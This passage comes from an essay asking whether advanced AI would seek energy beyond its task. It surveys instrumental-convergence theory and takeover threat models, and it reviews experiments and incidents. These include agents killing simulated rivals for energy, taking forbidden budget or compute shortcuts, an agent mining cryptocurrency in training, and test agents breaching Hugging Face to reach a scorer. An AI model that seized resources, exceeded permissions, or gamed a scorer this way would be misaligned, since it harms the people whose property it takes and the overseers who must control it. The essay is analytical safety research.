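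Good design can also replace scarce materials. The ore miners dug in 1900 was about 2% copper, and today's is about 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15%. Somewhere near 0.1%, copper no longer forms grains that a mill can separate, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium is far more common and can replace copper in many uses. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

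However, thinking is only one input to production. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically, but automating only research might not. A million brilliant engineers with one steel mill may find ways to get more out of it, but they can't build a second mill until the first has made the steel for it.

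Any designer would still face some delays. Solar panels on Earth take roughly a year to collect the energy used to make them. An industry that ran only on such panels, and used all their energy to make more, would take at least about eight months to double. To double every week, the panels would have to collect the energy used to make them and all the factories that produce them in ten days. That may be possible near the Sun, where the light is strong and collectors could be thin sheets of metal, but not with the panels people use now.

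Experiments take time as well. NASA's engineers had to leave their heat-resistant memory chip in an oven for a year and a half to learn that it would last that long. A superintelligence could choose better experiments and predict some results, but it would still need to test how a new alloy ages in conditions nobody has tried. Cargo also usually takes months or years to reach an asteroid, and a plant produces nothing while it is under construction. If the rest of the economy doubles every ten months, it will double more than twice during a two-year wait.

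Heat could slow the Mercury project far more than any of these. Lifting the last half of the planet's mass in four years would take about 4.5 × 10²¹ watts. If 1% of that leaked into the ground, the surface would have to reach about 1,750°C to radiate it away, hot enough to melt iron. To keep the surface at 430°C, about as hot as Mercury gets now by day, the machines would have to work some 70 times more slowly, taking nearly three centuries to lift that half of the planet. Cleverer machines might leak less heat or carry it off to radiators in space, but building those radiators would also be an enormous project. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core as a worry but leave it out of the calculation. IFLScience's *Humanity could make our own Dyson swarm* repeats a figure of 174 years from Forbes for a slower approach, without showing how it was calculated.

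### The case for slow growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points a year to growth. Binder argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, since his own figures imply far faster growth if it does. So the disagreement is largely about whether machines can take over every necessary task, including the last few per cent.

The sceptics have a good argument here, because those last few per cent can limit how fast everything else is built. Robots may learn to build a factory in a month, but it will still have to wait for its chips if making them depends on a handful of human specialists and a machine from a single Dutch supplier. One commenter on Binder's post thought production of the best chips was likely to be the main bottleneck, perhaps at the fourth doubling if not at the first. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the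 equipment an economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long delays by expanding. That is a fair answer about cost, but a cheap component can still hold up everything that needs it, as the vitamin parts in the NASA study show.

Present industry also supports the sceptics. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that robot production doubles about every three years. It could not grow much faster until new factories opened. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a robot move its joints accurately, also limits production. The world can make enough of them for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is 30 times present output, so there is no immediate shortage, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. But even a superintelligence with perfect plans for a robot would have to wait for more reducers before it could exceed that limit.

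Two other objections are weaker. One is that governments would forbid so much construction, as Texas has delayed data centres. Shulman replies that a country that allowed it could become rich and powerful enough to put pressure on others to follow. He may underestimate how long governments can hold out, but a ban would work only if all of them did. The other objection is that growth would stop when people had bought all they wanted. This could restrain an economy that serves human customers, but machines with goals of their own would not need customers.

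The sceptics' case is strongest for the next few decades. No factory has ever copied itself, and a machine industry that needs even 5% of its parts from people grows only as fast as people supply them. The case is weaker over centuries, because the industry has to achieve full closure only once. An industry that started at present human energy use and doubled every ten years, which is slow by Binder's reckoning, would still reach the Sun's whole output by about 2470. The early doublings would matter most to people alive at the time, because until the machines had a closed industry in space, they would depend on the Earth's mines, factories and power stations, which people need too.

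## Why would a machine seek more energy than its task needs?

More energy lets a machine do more of almost anything, or do it faster or more reliably. A machine whose goal is to get as much done as possible therefore has a reason to keep collecting energy long after it has enough for any ordinary task. This reason is strongest when the goal has no upper limit and the machine gives up almost nothing to get more energy. Philosophers disagree about how many AI systems would have such goals, and about how much harm those systems would cause to get the energy.

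### The chess robot and the digits of pi

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is a drive to acquire resources. He presented the paper at a conference in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), explains the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

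The robot can't play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to gather space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do work. With more electricity it could run more processors, examine more moves and play more games at once. Because its goal concerns only chess, it gives no weight to whoever was using the electricity before.

Omohundro assumes that a capable system will come to maximise expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose the robot can either win 100 games for certain or take a 60% chance of winning 200 and otherwise win none. The gamble has an expected value of 120 wins, so the robot takes it.

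He expects this behaviour because agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever without ending up anywhere better. An AI that could rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws.

That is a good reason to remove flaws that cause large losses, but not every flaw. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent loses little by keeping inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who can exploit them. Maximising expected utility doesn't by itself make a machine seek more resources, either. The machine must also have a goal that more resources would serve. If its utility function gives 1 to any future in which a particular kettle has boiled and 0 to every other future, the energy needed to boil that kettle gets it very close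 to the maximum.

Bostrom combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are true, a superintelligence could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal, and it would seek energy to do so.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence could have reason to gather vast resources even without the social motives, such as status, mates and influence, that often lead people to gather far more than they need. He reasoned that advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, such as faster thinking, backup copies or stronger defences, and that collecting them would become very easy. Once a machine can build a probe that copies itself, a single launch could start the settlement of much of the universe, so distant resources would be worth having even if each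 added very little. A machine that cared only about its home planet could use energy from other stars to work out how best to run the planet, or to guard it.

The claim that a machine would seek more energy than its task needs is strongest for an agent with no serious rivals. Bostrom accepts that resources may not be worth the effort to an agent without easy ways to gather them, and that rivals of similar power may take everything first. An AI that had to buy electricity from a grid would need a real use for each extra unit, but if it had a self-copying industry in space, even a slight use would justify gathering more.

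### When would an agent strip a region it does not care about?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put this reasoning into mathematical form. Their universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent tries to end with the highest possible total score, U:

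U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value the agent places on that state. The agent is indifferent to a region if this value is the same whatever happens there. It would then act in the region only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy in an outer region, where each unit it uses adds one point to its score. People live in an inner region, which holds another 10 units. To take those, the agent must spend some of its own energy on equipment, transport and overcoming resistance.

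| Situation | Score if it takes the 10 units | Score if it leaves them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking them costs 4 units | 106 | 100 | Take |
| Taking them costs 12 units | 98 | 100 | Leave |
| Taking them costs 4 units, and the agent gets 3 points for an untouched inner region | 106 | 103 | Take |
| Taking them costs 4 units, and the agent gets 8 points for an untouched inner region | 106 | 108 | Leave |
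| Taking them costs 4 units, and the score cannot rise above 90 | 90 | 90 | Neither |

Abundant energy in the outer region does not protect the inner region from an agent that always wants more. Even if the outer region held a billion units, using 4 units to take the inner region's energy would still add six points. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. The agent would leave the inner region alone if extraction used too much energy to be worthwhile, or if the agent had a strong enough preference for keeping the region as it is.

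The proof uses a "cheap lunch", the paper's term for a plan that needs some resources but later recovers them, such as building a solar panel. If such a plan exists in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and the resources gained let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best strategy takes resources from that region. The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as the gain exceeds the most that the region's condition could matter to it. When extra energy adds nothing to the score, taking it and leaving it are equally good, and the model doesn't predict which the agent will do.

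The plan can use only resources that the agent's other projects leave idle. If the agent could invest the same 4 units in the outer region and get 20 back, it should do that first. Similarly, a machine industry doubling every year in space might have no equipment to spare for the Earth. But this only postpones the problem, because the agent in the model cares only about its final score and turns to the inner region when the better investments run out.

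The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something. Suppose extracting the first unit in the inner region uses 0.2 units, the second 0.4, the third 0.6 and so on. The agent gains from the first four, breaks even on the fifth and leaves the other five.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a toy universe made of bits, in which an agent strips regions almost completely. The agent can burn a bit anywhere to gain one unit of energy, and can use one unit to switch a bit to the value it prefers. As long as it has enough uses for the energy elsewhere, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. If it does care about the region, it switches some of the bits to its preferred value and burns the rest, which is no better for anyone who lived there and liked the old pattern. An agent's interest in a region therefore protects the inhabitants only if the agent wants something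 like what they want.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the energy and materials needed to extract the Earth's resources would be enough to deter a machine. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries on average about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. Burning all the living matter would therefore yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so a machine would have much more reason to want the light than the forests. Collecting that light would take relatively little energy, since solar panels on the ground generate as much as was used to make them in about a year. The Earth's protection would have to come mostly from people's ability to resist.

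In the model, the agent understands its universe perfectly, always finds the best plan and stands outside the world, where nobody can alter it. Other agents are only features of the regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the model has little bearing on which plans a system with limited abilities would actually find. It is mainly useful for showing that anyone who argues that people's energy is safe must establish that taking it would use a lot of resources, that the machine would value leaving it alone, or that the machine would have no use for more.

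### What does Turner's theorem prove?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from an agent with a particular kind of goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked how many of an agent's possible goals would favour keeping its options open. David Thorstad explains their theorem and criticises it at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

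Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. One leads to shutdown, after which nothing changes. The other leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent can choose which one to stay in. There are four possible endings, and rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to them in 24 ways. In 18 of these, the reward of 4 is in one of the three rooms, so the best policy is to enter the hall. Shutdown is best in the other six.

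Turner and colleagues measure a position's power by the reward an agent could expect from it, averaged over the goals the agent might have. Across the 24 ways of shuffling the rewards, the best available reward averages 3.75 in the hall and 2.5 at shutdown, so the hall gives more power. They prove that if one position's possible futures include a copy of another's, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first position as favour the second.

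Energy seems to fit this pattern, since a machine with a gigawatt can do everything it could do with a megawatt, and more. But the theorem covers only options. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources, which would include energy, at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad challenges this way of counting. Suppose somebody puts ten rooms behind the shutdown door, and in each one the machine would harmlessly count sheep. Ten of the 13 endings now involve counting sheep. By the same reasoning, 77% of the shuffles would favour counting sheep, and developers could make a dangerous machine safe by telling it about the rooms.

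A defender of the theorem could reply that any sensible agent would see all ten rooms as much the same. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but says it gives up the original argument. If ten nearly identical rooms are no more attractive than one shutdown state, we can't predict much about what an agent will choose by counting endings. The objection also applies to energy. The Sun's output would let a machine do a vast number of new things, but the machine has a reason to want it only if the difference between those things and what it can already do matters to its goal.

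He also objects that nobody picks an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he was never close to having those numbers reversed. An AI's training likewise pushes it towards some goals and away from others.

This criticism is fair if the theorem is read as a forecast, but training may leave many possible goals open. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who consider only goals that fit an agent's training. They argue that an agent with such a goal would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is also mathematical. They assume that the agent learns a goal of this kind and do not test whether real systems do.

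### From useful energy to catastrophe

Thorstad's main complaint is that people who worry about power-seeking AI often run together three claims. Applied to energy, they are:

1. More energy would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue more energy.
3. They would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. And hardly anyone who wants more money wants to rule the world.

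Energy is useful, but whether an AI would pursue it depends on what else the AI values. A system that runs a hospital could benefit from a second generator and still be unwilling to take one from the hospital next door. Whether the pursuit of energy would lead to catastrophe also depends on how much energy the AI takes and where. An AI that covered enough empty desert with solar panels to average 100 gigawatts, day and night, would have nearly twice the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. That would be far more than any present task needs, but it would not by itself make humanity lose control of anything important.

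Thorstad says the catastrophic claim holds only if an AI's goals are badly wrong, and he describes two ways they could be. The AI might give far too little weight to the loss of human control. Or it might give that loss a reasonable weight but value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss. He calls this "rapid swamping".

If an AI values energy in proportion to the amount it has, the energy available in space can swamp even a very large fixed penalty for harming people. Suppose an AI scores one point for each gigawatt of power it uses for a year, and loses a billion points, once, if it disempowers humanity. If doing so gave it all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 170 million gigawatts, it would make up the loss in about six years. If it gained the whole output of the Sun this way, it would make up the loss in less than a tenth of a second. A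 fixed penalty works better if the value the AI places on extra energy levels off.

Thorstad doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence with such a crude goal. Language models understand instructions much better than simple programs, which can badly misinterpret what their designers want. For example, an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad told GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

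This is decent evidence that a future system would know that "cure cancer" is not permission to harm people, but much weaker evidence that it would act on this knowledge when restraint meant giving something up. A model loses nothing by refusing in conversation, so tests in which systems have to act are more informative. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but does not claim to have shown that they would be restrained.

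### Weak biases and positions that cannot be ranked

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers an agent with randomly picked desires. According to Clark, Gallow finds that this biases the agent towards some choices but doesn't guarantee them. The agent is biased towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that "afford more choices later on". But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, and he thinks we should give no better than even odds that the agent will make choices that promote it.

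Extra energy usually gives an agent more choices, so a weak bias towards collecting it is probably consistent with Gallow's analysis. It is much harder to show that an agent would be biased towards taking energy from people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An AI that wanted to keep its options open might gather energy from the asteroid belt and leave people able to act for themselves.

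Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the original argument. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more likely. Suppose one position offers everything that another does and can improve on it in every direction. He proves that an agent that maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others is almost certain to choose the better position, whatever its goals. It might also take some risk to get there. He suggests that energy, like money and computing power, could improve an agent's position in this way, though he admits that this is an idealisation.

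Gallow has said that a similar definition of power makes the conclusion true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then everyone has a reason to want it. In practice, getting energy requires giving something up, and most choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

Tarsney shows how much this matters by proving that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of power. With four possible outcomes, it works like this:

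- Position A lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
- Position B lets the agent raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each.

An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should choose A, where it is certain to be satisfied, over B, where its chance is five in six. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should choose B, where its chance is one half instead of one third. Both agents choose the position that gives them more power to get what they want. But nobody can say which position most agents would choose without knowing how common each kind of agent is.

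An AI might face a similar choice between a small power station that nobody else could switch off and a much larger supply from a grid that people control. An easily satisfied AI would probably prefer the secure supply, while an ambitious AI might prefer the large one. Knowing that AI systems tend to seek power would not help predict the choice.

The problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such power is close to the best position an agent that maximises expected utility could have, whether it is easy or hard to please. He expects it to tempt most such agents unless their prospects are already very good without it or the downsides of seeking it are very large. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, he thinks convergence may be of rather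 little use for predicting what agents will do.

The theory predicts less about early AI systems, because they would still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It predicts more about a machine with its own industry in space and no opponent able to stop it, which would be much closer to near-absolute power. People would be least able to correct such a machine, and an AI's good behaviour while it still needs people would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. Even a rough prediction might matter a great deal. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

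One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly a contest once people want different things and refuse to give way.

A collector that catches sunlight on its way out of the solar system uses energy that nobody else can use, so by itself it takes nothing from anyone and disempowers nobody. It could hurt people if it shaded the Earth, or if the machine used the energy to build weapons or buy up the world's copper. Instrumental convergence may therefore give a machine a reason to collect sunlight in space without giving it much reason to take anyone's electricity. The displacement argument also depends on the claim that taking people's energy as well would be worth the effort.

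### Would a few gigawatts be enough?

An AI with a limited goal might never need the Sun. It could stop at three gigawatts, for example, which is about 5% of the average power that data centres used in 2025. It might stop there because it had achieved its goal, because getting more energy would take more effort than it was worth, or because its goals included a limit on how much it used.

But even a goal that sounds small can justify using more energy. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it checks. If checking takes nothing the agent wants for another purpose, it has a reason to keep checking forever and to gather more resources to do so.

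A simple example shows why this is possible and why it is easy to prevent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has made a mistake, and each check finds and corrects nine mistakes in ten. The first check makes success more likely by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the tenth by about a billionth of a percentage point. If the agent's goal includes no penalty for using energy, even the tenth check is worth making. But if each check carried a penalty of a millionth of the value of success, the agent would stop after four. A very small penalty is enough to restrain an agent with a goal like this, provided that it also covers energy used by the agent's copies and tools.

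Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could be disastrous, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that not every superintelligence would stop at a few gigawatts, because AI companies would keep building more ambitious ones. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. Customers want AI that solves hard problems, and an AI that gives up easily will solve fewer of them. If one company did settle for an easygoing AI, its competitors would keep building more persistent ones.

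The commercial part of this answer is strong, but a company can want a persistent AI without wanting one that seeks unlimited energy. Companies pay for their electricity, so an AI that used a gigawatt for a megawatt job would also be a failure. The most profitable AI might work tirelessly on a cure for cancer and never exceed its power allowance.

Developers will soon notice an AI that does too little and will have time to replace it, but they may not be able to replace one that has already taken too much. An AI that has kept within its allowance so far may never have had the chance to exceed it. Yudkowsky makes this point about people, saying that a man who shows no interest in ruling the universe has never been offered the chance.

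Another of Yudkowsky's replies concerns an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed this approach, known as satisficing, in 1956. An AI of this kind that also tried to minimize effort might build a more ambitious AI to do the work, because that could be the easiest plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the same warning. The second AI would meet the original target, but nothing would make it stop there.

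This shows that a satisficing AI could build such a successor, but not that it probably would. If it looked for the easiest adequate plan, it would be very unlikely to create a superintelligence to run a city's traffic lights. It might create one to cure cancer, if that were easier than finding the cure itself. An AI whose goals limited the energy used by anything it built would also have a reason to give its successor the same limit. The reply is therefore a serious objection to relying on satisficing, but a weaker objection to designing an AI that values restraint.

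Yudkowsky also argues that training would probably give an AI a messy collection of goals, perhaps a hundred of them. At least one would probably have no natural limit, so the AI could always do slightly better with one more erg, which is a ten-millionth of a joule. The strength of this argument depends on how likely each goal is to have no limit, which nobody knows. If each of a hundred goals had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one such goal would be 99.4%. With a 0.1% chance each, it would be only about 10%. The goals would not really be independent either, because the same training would produce them all. And an AI with one such goal might still show restraint if its other goals gave it stronger reasons to.

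Another advantage of his argument about developers is that it doesn't require most AI systems to want more. A single system that did, starting with three gigawatts and doubling its supply every year, would pass humanity's present energy use in about 13 years if nobody stopped it. People wouldn't necessarily be safe even if every AI wanted little energy. A thousand AI systems that each used three gigawatts would need about a sixth as much power as humanity uses now, so a limit on each system would protect people only if something also limited the number of systems.

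## Do present AI systems seek resources nobody told them to seek?

Present AI systems do seek resources nobody told them to seek, but rarely in careful tests. They have taken money and computing time without permission, usually because they could not finish an assigned task without them. No evidence so far clearly shows a system that seeks resources whatever its task, and no system in these tests and incidents acquired a source of energy.

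This section is about agents, meaning language models connected to tools that let them run programs as well as write text. Thorstad points out that a resource can be useful to an agent that never pursues it, so evidence that agents seek resources has to come from what they do.

### Three explanations

An agent that takes a resource without permission may need it for the assigned task, as instrumental convergence predicts. A courier might borrow a colleague's van to make a delivery for the same reason.

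The agent may instead be imitating its training text. Language models learn by predicting what people have written, which includes a great many stories about hungry characters fighting over food. Or the agent may have a lasting preference for resources and gather them whatever its task. Each explanation predicts different behaviour:

| Situation | Means to the task | Imitation of training text | Lasting preference |
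|---|---|---|---|
| The resource does not help with the task | Agent leaves it | Depends on whether the scene resembles a familiar story | Agent takes it |
| Researchers reword the scene but keep the same facts | Little change | Possibly a large change | Little change |
| The agent finishes its task | Agent stops gathering | Depends on what the scene suggests next | Agent keeps gathering |

The explanations can also combine. The agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests was treating the means of opening chests as something like an end. An agent trained on thousands of tasks in which extra computing time helps could conceivably come to seek computing time even when a task doesn't require it.

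### Simulated agents that run out of energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents compete directly for energy. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and reaching an energy source provides 50. An agent that runs out dies. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The agents receive these rules but no instruction to survive or to gather anything.

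When energy was plentiful, the agents gathered it, shared it and reproduced. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly settled down once they had ample energy and the population had reached its limit, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. GPT-4o agents also occasionally attacked one another, even though the grid still had energy sources.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could add at most about 20 more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One attacker warned its target, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

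Masumori and Ikegami attribute this behaviour to survival habits that models learn from human writing. But the set-up also encourages it. Under the rules, agents can "attack and kill" others for energy, and the form they fill in each turn has spaces for naming a target and for their "thoughts and feelings". Milder wording, such as "attack" alone, gave similar results, but violence was still one of a handful of options.

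There were also very few trials. All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83.3% would be five attacks out of six.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original aggression may reflect a real survival instinct, since an agent has little reason to kill if it thinks nothing is at stake. But the energy and the danger were the same in both versions, so imitation explains the change at least as well. With six trials in each version, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve.

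The results of another test are harder to explain by a single survival drive. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that crossing it would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked its neighbour in half the scarcity trials, obeyed every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had given its energy away, obeyed only a third of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the scarcity trials, so it is also unclear whether larger models are more aggressive, as Masumori and Ikegami conclude.

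*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) cites earlier simulations with similar conflicts, in which agents often overused shared resources and stopped cooperating when their survival was at stake. Together, these results make it likely that some models will take energy from another agent when a scenario presents that as the way to survive. They are much weaker evidence of what a model would do in ordinary work.

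### Office tasks with a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on realistic office tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. In one, a cloud service was about to run short of money, and the agent could take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent had to submit a job to a set of AI chips before a deadline, and could use a larger-quota account that nobody had assigned to it. Some other tasks tested whether agents would interfere with shutdown or maintenance controls.

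Ten models each attempted seven tasks in eight versions, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. Three tasks, including the budget task, produced 73 of the cases. The other four, including the chip-quota task, produced only 13 in total, so agents rarely took extra computing time.

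The differences between versions are more informative than the overall rate. The numbers below follow from the paper's percentages and totals:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
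| Rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents almost never took a shortcut that didn't help, even when it was allowed. They took forbidden shortcuts most often when they had no other way to finish. This is good evidence that they usually took the resource to complete the task, since agents with a lasting preference for money or computing time should also have taken allowed shortcuts that didn't help. However, only 60 of those 210 runs involved the budget or the chip quota, which is too few to rule out a preference that appears in one run in a hundred.

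In one run of the budget task with the official route blocked, an agent running on GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Ignorance of the rules explains few of these cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used an AI model to help review the records, and found that the agent was taking a shortcut towards its task in 83 of the 86. In 74 of those it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the limits before it acted. When the researchers repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the obstacle cut this to 4 of 18.

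The tasks were short and had no real users. The researchers found clear signs in only 11 runs that the model suspected it was being tested, but a model may suspect this without writing it down.

Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, also found very low rates of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an agent's users don't share. They tested agents in four realistic settings that gave them chances to acquire resources or protect themselves. The rate was near zero for every model except Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3% of runs in one setting. Instructions written to make agents more independent and goal-directed could raise the rate a great deal, but instructions taken from real products rarely did.

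InstrumentalEval (2025), an earlier benchmark by He and colleagues, tests whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, makes it more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues rate the benchmark as only moderately realistic and say it mixes what models can do with what they tend to choose. The difference matters because a model that can pursue such goals may not tend to do so.

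### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The strongest candidate for a preference that goes beyond the task was found by accident. *Let It Flow* (2025) is the developers' own account of ROME, an Alibaba agent that writes and runs software. A firewall flagged traffic from their training servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital money. The developers suspected a faulty configuration or an outside attacker. But the alerts came back in several training runs, at times when the agent was running code, and the developers found in the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

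The developers concluded that the AI system had diverted some of the chips meant for its training to cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had told it to do this, and its tasks didn't require it. The developers call such behaviour "instrumental side effects", but the term does little to explain the mining, which didn't help the system complete its tasks.

A lasting preference for money could explain these facts, but so could imitation. The developers' training data included about a million software repositories, and public code contains many mining programs. Trial and error could also be responsible, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a useless action that happens to occur during a successful attempt.

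More detailed records could help decide between these explanations. If the agent mined across unrelated tasks, saved the proceeds and later spent them on more computing power, a lasting preference would become much more likely. If it ran a familiar mining program and then ignored the earnings, imitation or accident would be a better explanation. The developers don't say how many cases there were or report any of the agent's reasoning, so their account is weak evidence for any particular motive. It is much better evidence that an agent can take computing time nobody offered it, provided the developers read their logs correctly.

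### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them computer-security puzzles, many of which could not be solved in the required way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents had written. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had an AI system label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have several reasons:

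| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the automatic scorer, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials were mostly interested in access to other people's computers as a way to pass a test, not as a resource to acquire for its own sake. The main reason was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60% of these agents, and to find solutions or records of other attempts for roughly another 30%. The remaining tenth or so had other main reasons.

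Their behaviour fits this reading. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its puzzle, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no link. Some agents also gave up their remaining computing budget, or risked ending their runs, to get information for the others. An agent that valued resources for their own sake probably wouldn't do that unless it valued the group's resources more than its own.

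Some evidence does point to a broader interest. A few agents wrote about building up general capabilities for the group, and some obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, though the investigators don't know whether the agents used it. The investigators also had no time to check the labels carefully, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, for their analysis.

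The investigation did not cover how training had led to this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether it appeared suddenly. The answers would help distinguish between the explanations. For example, if earlier training had rewarded agents for gaining access to other systems, they might keep doing so in tasks where access was no use.

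The incident is therefore weak evidence for a lasting drive to acquire resources, but much stronger evidence that a narrow goal can lead agents to take other people's things. A company whose servers have been broken into suffers the same damage whichever explanation is right. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

### From computing time to energy

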